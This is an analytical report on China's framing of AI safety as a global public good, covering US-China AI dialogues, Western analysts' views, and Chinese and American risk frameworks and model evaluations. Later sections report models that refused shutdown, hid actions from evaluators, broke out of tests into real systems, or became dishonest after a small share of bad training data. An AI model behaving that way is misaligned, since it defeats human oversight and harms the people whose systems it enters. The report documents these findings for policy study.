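On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. He wrote that pacing AI development globally would require cooperation with China. But he also wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

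Two days later, China's foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. An editorial in the state-run newspaper *Global Times* objected more fully, dismissing the essay as a veiled call to contain China and, in essence, a "Cold War playbook". ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, carried both responses. Such an editorial is a good guide to official thinking but not a statement of policy, and Guo's quoted words did not reject slower development as such.

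China also had no offer of a slowdown from Washington to reject. Amodei was speaking for a company, and on 13 September President Trump had said that "whoever wins AI, wins" while playing down calls for his administration to step in.

A government can call safety a public good and still oppose a slowdown. The claim implies that countries will do too little for safety if each acts alone, but the remedy could be slower development, better tests, shared warnings or something else. A government that thinks the systems now in development are fairly safe could want more testing but no slowdown. Opposing a slowdown is harder to defend if safety methods lag far behind capability, as some of China's own laboratory heads argue, because time to catch up would then be one of the main things safety work needs.

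The Chinese answer is that a slowdown must apply on equal terms. This follows from the Initiative, which demanded "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" three years before Amodei's essay. If both countries slow down while one cuts off the other's chip supply, the country that is behind may be unable to catch up. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society described Beijing's question to the Associated Press: if the United States wants cooperation on frontier safety while restricting China's access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

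The earlier two-state model helps show the limits of this answer. Each state gets 4 if both are careful and 1 if neither is, and a lead adds L to the leading state's payoff and subtracts L from the other's. Suppose the United States is ahead. A pact that makes both countries careful but freezes the American lead gives China 4 − L. Without a pact, China gets 1 if it catches up completely. If L is 2.4, China gets 1.6 from the unequal pact and still does better than by racing, but if L is 4, it gets nothing from the pact and would do better to race. A pact that let China catch up would give it 4 in either case.

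China therefore has good reason to insist on equal terms, and can do so without contradicting its claim that AI safety is a public good. But refusing every unequal agreement makes sense only if the lead in AI matters a great deal compared with the danger. A government that took the risk of catastrophe as seriously as the scientists who signed the Venice statement might accept some disadvantage to reduce it, particularly since American chip controls can continue whether or not China cooperates on safety. By the same reasoning, Washington could offer to relax some controls in return for precautions it could verify.

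### Talks with the United States

China and the United States held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* called this affirmation the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries as of July 2026. The Geneva dialogue lapsed when the American administration changed.

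Trump and Xi agreed to a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to China in May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo said that the two "leading AI powers" needed to work together for AI to contribute to the "common welfare of the international community". Guo's statement comes close to treating US-China cooperation as a service to everyone else, although it referred to AI development and governance together.

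Trade officials took over much of the coordination. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which cited Reuters, said this was because the trade teams had the most regular and stable channel after many rounds of negotiation. It predicted that the talks would lean towards trade-related matters, including export controls. That focus suits China's view that safety and access should be negotiated together, but it may also allow disputes over tariffs and chips to hold up safety measures.

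China's commerce ministry confirmed that the first session of the China-U.S. AI dialogue took place in September 2026, during the eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's state visit to the United States later that week, the two leaders formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. In their announcements, the White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are otherwise almost identical. Neither defines an incident, so each government could decide for itself what it has to report.

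Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans more specifically. The two governments would use the dialogue there to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both would help safety. Every country could use the testing methods if the two governments published them, but alerts sent only to Washington and Beijing would be a club good.

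On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. Neither China nor the United States signed, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). China's absence somewhat weakens its claim to lead on AI governance, especially as it had signed at Bletchley and at the earlier Paris summit. But the text set no deadlines or common limits on risk, so signing it would have shown little about China's willingness to accept constraints.

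On 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate round of the dialogue due that month, so the September session is the only confirmed one. Just before the summit, the United States had tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

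Xi chaired the APEC leaders' meeting in the same city that day. A year earlier, he had used the forum to promote WAICO and public goods in AI. This time, in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), he called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged members to build an open ecosystem and apply AI widely.

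## How do Western analysts read the framing, and what has China supplied?

Most Western analysts write about China's AI safety language as a whole and say little about the phrase "global public good". They broadly agree that Chinese scientists and officials discuss catastrophic risk more openly than they did before 2023. They disagree about the motive, and so about how much other countries can expect from China. Chinese institutions' publications and the government's requirements for Chinese developers offer a way to test these readings.

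### Worried experts with few resources

Singer and colleagues think a small circle of scientists and policy advisers is sincerely worried about catastrophic risk and has gained influence. Their June 2025 account for the Carnegie Endowment draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents.

The evidence for sincerity is good. Andrew Yao told the World AI Conference in July 2024 that humans were creating a far more powerful species and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". The conference was still a mostly domestic event, so he was not simply trying to please foreigners.

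The experts' influence on policy is harder to prove. Later that month the Communist Party's Third Plenum, which sets policy for the next five years, called for an AI safety supervision system in a passage on public-safety matters such as pandemics. In April 2025 the Politburo called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues suggest that the experts may have shaped these positions, but the leaders could have reached them on their own. They also describe the experts as a minority among policymakers who care more about growth, and think the state backs CnAISDA mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions. Public opinion may not help the experts much either. According to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), warnings of AI doom feel remote and distinctly Western to many people in China.

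More recent evidence of influence is stronger. In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose aims conflict with people's and which endangers humanity's existence, though it did not call for slower development. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks no Chinese publication of such authority had described this danger more strongly. *Qiushi* is written for Party members, so the article is hard to dismiss as diplomacy, although it appeared just before Xi met Trump.

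In AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest put more weight on the lack of resources. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission had by then publicly confirmed that the government backed CnAISDA, but the association still had no staff or budget of its own. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. DeepSeek did not sign the slightly expanded version that CnAISDA presented in July 2025.

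A few Chinese companies had also signed the international commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, which ask developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and act when a model reaches them. None of these companies had fulfilled the commitments, and compliance elsewhere was also uneven.

### A seat at the table, or an opening for an agreement

DigiChina explains CnAISDA more simply, as a way for China to join meetings it was missing. The Chinese government said in 2017 that it would take an active part in governing AI globally, and it sent representatives to every AI safety summit. But it did not belong to the network of AI safety institutes, at least partly because it had no such institute. Some Chinese experts attended the network's first meeting, but only as individuals. An association built mainly to represent China abroad fits this explanation well.

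Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, writes that Beijing wants an equal place in setting AI standards. This gives little indication of what China would do with that place. Chinese developers might follow standards more readily if their government had helped write them, but China could also use an equal say to weaken any it disliked.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, is more hopeful. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese statements as evidence that China wants to coordinate. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that humans must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said at Davos that reckless competition between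 countries would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore.

These statements are some evidence of China's position because both speakers represented the government. But MIRI chose its quotations to support its argument. It quotes Xi's 2026 warning about loss of control and omits his call, in the same speech, to oppose "overstretching" national security. It also dates CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, four months too late. More importantly, agreeing that AI needs rules is much easier than accepting inspectors or limits on training. Washington has not offered China an agreement that requires either, so China's willingness to sign one is untested.

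### Influence abroad and control at home

More sceptical analysts think China uses the language to gain influence in developing countries, spread its technology or resist American export controls. The introduction to DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 World AI Conference calls the event a crucial venue for Beijing to "pitch an alternate model for global AI development". Tsinghua University's security studies centre, CISS, notes that some people in Washington saw WAICO as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains.

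Some of the best evidence for this view comes from the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, published in September 2026. Alongside models that deceive their evaluators, the framework lists a supply-chain risk from countries that use export controls and technological monopolies to hold back others. Under this classification, American chip controls are a threat to AI *anquan*. A Chinese official who calls for cooperation on *anquan* could therefore mean, among other things, that Washington should lift those controls.

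In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, Channing Lee (2026) argues that Americans mainly debate safety against speed, while the main Chinese debate is about political control against speed. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six categories of AI risk. He began with hostile forces using fake audio and video to stir up unrest, and his remedies included stronger Party leadership and tighter management of online information. The ministries responsible for industry want rapid adoption, with a target of over 70% for AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Lee finds that the experts on frontier risk have far less authority than either group, and questions whose control Xi means when he calls for human control of AI.

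Lee describes the government's priorities convincingly, though a minister of state security could be expected to start with political security. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) also warns that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes the quietness of the Chinese debate to control rather than consent, so citizens' silence is poor evidence that they feel safe. Still, a party that wants control has its own reason to fear a system nobody can control. Precautions against a runaway model would protect everyone, while censorship protects the Party without helping other countries.

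In reply to such suspicions, Tsinghua CISS concedes that no major power wants to fall behind in AI, but repeats the argument that no country can manage the most serious risks alone. On this view, rivalry is a reason to talk about safety, and evidence of rivalry does not prove that the talk is insincere.

Chan (2026) concludes in *How China became climate-pilled* that Chinese policymakers believe climate change is dangerous and also want energy security. China invested in clean energy partly because it depends on imported oil and gas, but it is also trying to move away from coal, which it has in abundance, and to cut emissions from steel, aluminium and cement. China could likewise gain influence from its AI safety language and still mean it. The strongest evidence of sincerity would be precautions that burden China and bring it little diplomatic or commercial reward.

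### Tests and thresholds from Shanghai

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and have since issued version 2.0. Its six stages run from identifying risks and setting thresholds to reducing the risks and supervising the whole process. The framework sets red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as early warnings that call for stronger precautions. The lines cover cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

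The laboratory also tests models against these risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports its first results, which covered seven areas, including self-replication and collusion between AI agents. Concordia AI carried out the biological and chemical tests. AI Frontiers pointed out that the laboratory used Inspect, free evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute. A state-backed Chinese laboratory therefore benefited from a public good that Britain had paid for.

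*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated five of the areas and covered 13 models, eight Chinese and five American, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A model could become dishonest in unrelated areas when only 1–5% of its training examples were bad. Newer reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones, although a new training method cut the resulting shifts in opinion by up to 62%. Instructions to behave safely gave only superficial protection when agents built up their own memories and tools.

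In cybersecurity, the models quickly solved easy and medium puzzles but consistently failed those that needed long planning. That finding was soon out of date. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that by September, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot had all acted outside the limits of their tests, and some had broken into real organisations' systems.

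Liu and colleagues also write that "AI safety is a global public good". Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, is a co-author, so the phrase appears under his name even if he did not use it in his 2024 speech.

Anyone can read these reports and reuse the methods, so they meet the economist's definition of a public good. Their value to other countries depends on how much they add to existing work. AI Frontiers judged China's evaluations and safety research far less mature than those in the United States and Britain, but even a weaker test can help if it catches failures that others miss. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides another set of frontier-risk tests from an institute in Beijing.

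### Safety for models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are China's main contribution to AI as a public good. They also make safety harder to provide, because many of the precautions in the Shanghai framework depend on the developer keeping control of a model after release.

Tse and colleagues, who work for Concordia AI and Z.AI (the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI), wrote their November 2026 framework to deal with this. They want open models to trigger a warning at a lower capability level than closed ones because open models have fewer protections after release. They also note that a fix reaches users only if downstream developers choose to install it.

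They leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That is debatable, since a model can't be withdrawn once people have downloaded it, even if it turns out to be dangerous. Even so, a leading Chinese developer has helped explain publicly why its own way of releasing models needs wider safety margins. The framework is voluntary guidance for developers in general.

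### The government's own framework

TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, under the guidance of the internet regulator. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in it, including help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and loss of human control. The framework's remedies include keeping sensitive weapons data out of training and building "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. For open models, it recommends little more than closer assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

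Sheehan and Singer think the framework is mainly for readers in China. The regulator released it, with an English translation, at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the UN General Assembly the following week. The first version had led to a draft plan for technical standards within four months. This is some of the better evidence against the view that Chinese safety language is only diplomacy. But they also found that the framework did not lay the groundwork for any particular international agreement, which gives less support to MIRI's hopes.

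Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, the day the foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay. In it, TC260 describes models that refused to shut down, hid their actions from evaluators or broke out of a test into real systems. It warns that AI is starting to improve itself and that humans may not be able to predict or control where this leads. It also calls for research into agreed norms for catastrophic risks, with WAICO as one place for countries to cooperate. But it still makes innovation the first priority and gives development and *anquan* equal weight.

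The new version is also guidance. In an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said it was not compulsory but that regulators could use it to assess companies.

### What is missing

Chinese institutions have mostly supplied documents, tests and forums. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) introduces its annual series as "a public good for the international community", and a free report is a public good. The Singapore Consensus on research priorities, which Tse and colleagues cite on the dangers of misuse, is one too, but it only identifies research that somebody still has to pay for and carry out.

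The largest gap is in the weakest-link part of AI safety, where only China can ensure that its laboratories take precautions. As of late 2026, there is no sign that China generally requires developers to test frontier models for catastrophic risks before release. The government could probably introduce such a requirement, because its 2023 rules on generative AI already make companies assess their systems, mainly for politically sensitive content. A state-led project began building a safety benchmark in July 2026, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Richard Chen, 2026) mentions data leaks and hallucinations as the concerns.

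One reason may be that some official advisers do not consider the worst risks urgent. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. The same think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

Outsiders also know little about what Chinese companies find in their own tests. DeepSeek reportedly evaluates its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results. Lee suggests that Chinese developers worry more about breaking content rules, which could threaten their business immediately, than about a distant catastrophe. Unpublished tests can still make a model safer, but other governments cannot learn from the results or use them to check that the model is safe.

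Some of these gaps are common across countries. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### The same test for the United States

American institutions have supplied more of the tools and published more of the findings, but the federal government has done little more than China's to require precautions against catastrophe.

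| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Free testing methods** | The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and evaluations | The CyBench security tests, which Liu and colleagues use |
| **Government checks on models** | Compulsory, but mainly for political content | A pre-release review that is officially voluntary, according to the German Marshall Fund |
| **Developers' own findings** | DeepSeek reportedly keeps its frontier-risk results private | Anthropic and OpenAI have reported deceptive behaviour by AI systems, as Singer and colleagues note |

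The American review covers risks that China's compulsory checks largely miss, and companies may find it hard to refuse the review. But no general federal AI law backs it, so an administration could drop it easily. Trump has also rejected calls to slow frontier development.

American funding for international safety work has also been uncertain. The United States committed $11 million to the network of AI safety institutes, but $3.8 million was to come through its foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration largely dismantled in 2025. That June, the Commerce Department renamed its safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept many of its main functions.

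Publication by American companies is a contribution because researchers anywhere can study the failures they report, but it depends largely on the companies' willingness to continue. Washington does not claim, as Xi does, to be providing the world with public goods in AI, so it is harder to accuse of inconsistency. People in other countries, though, face the same danger from an unsafe model whether it is American or Chinese.
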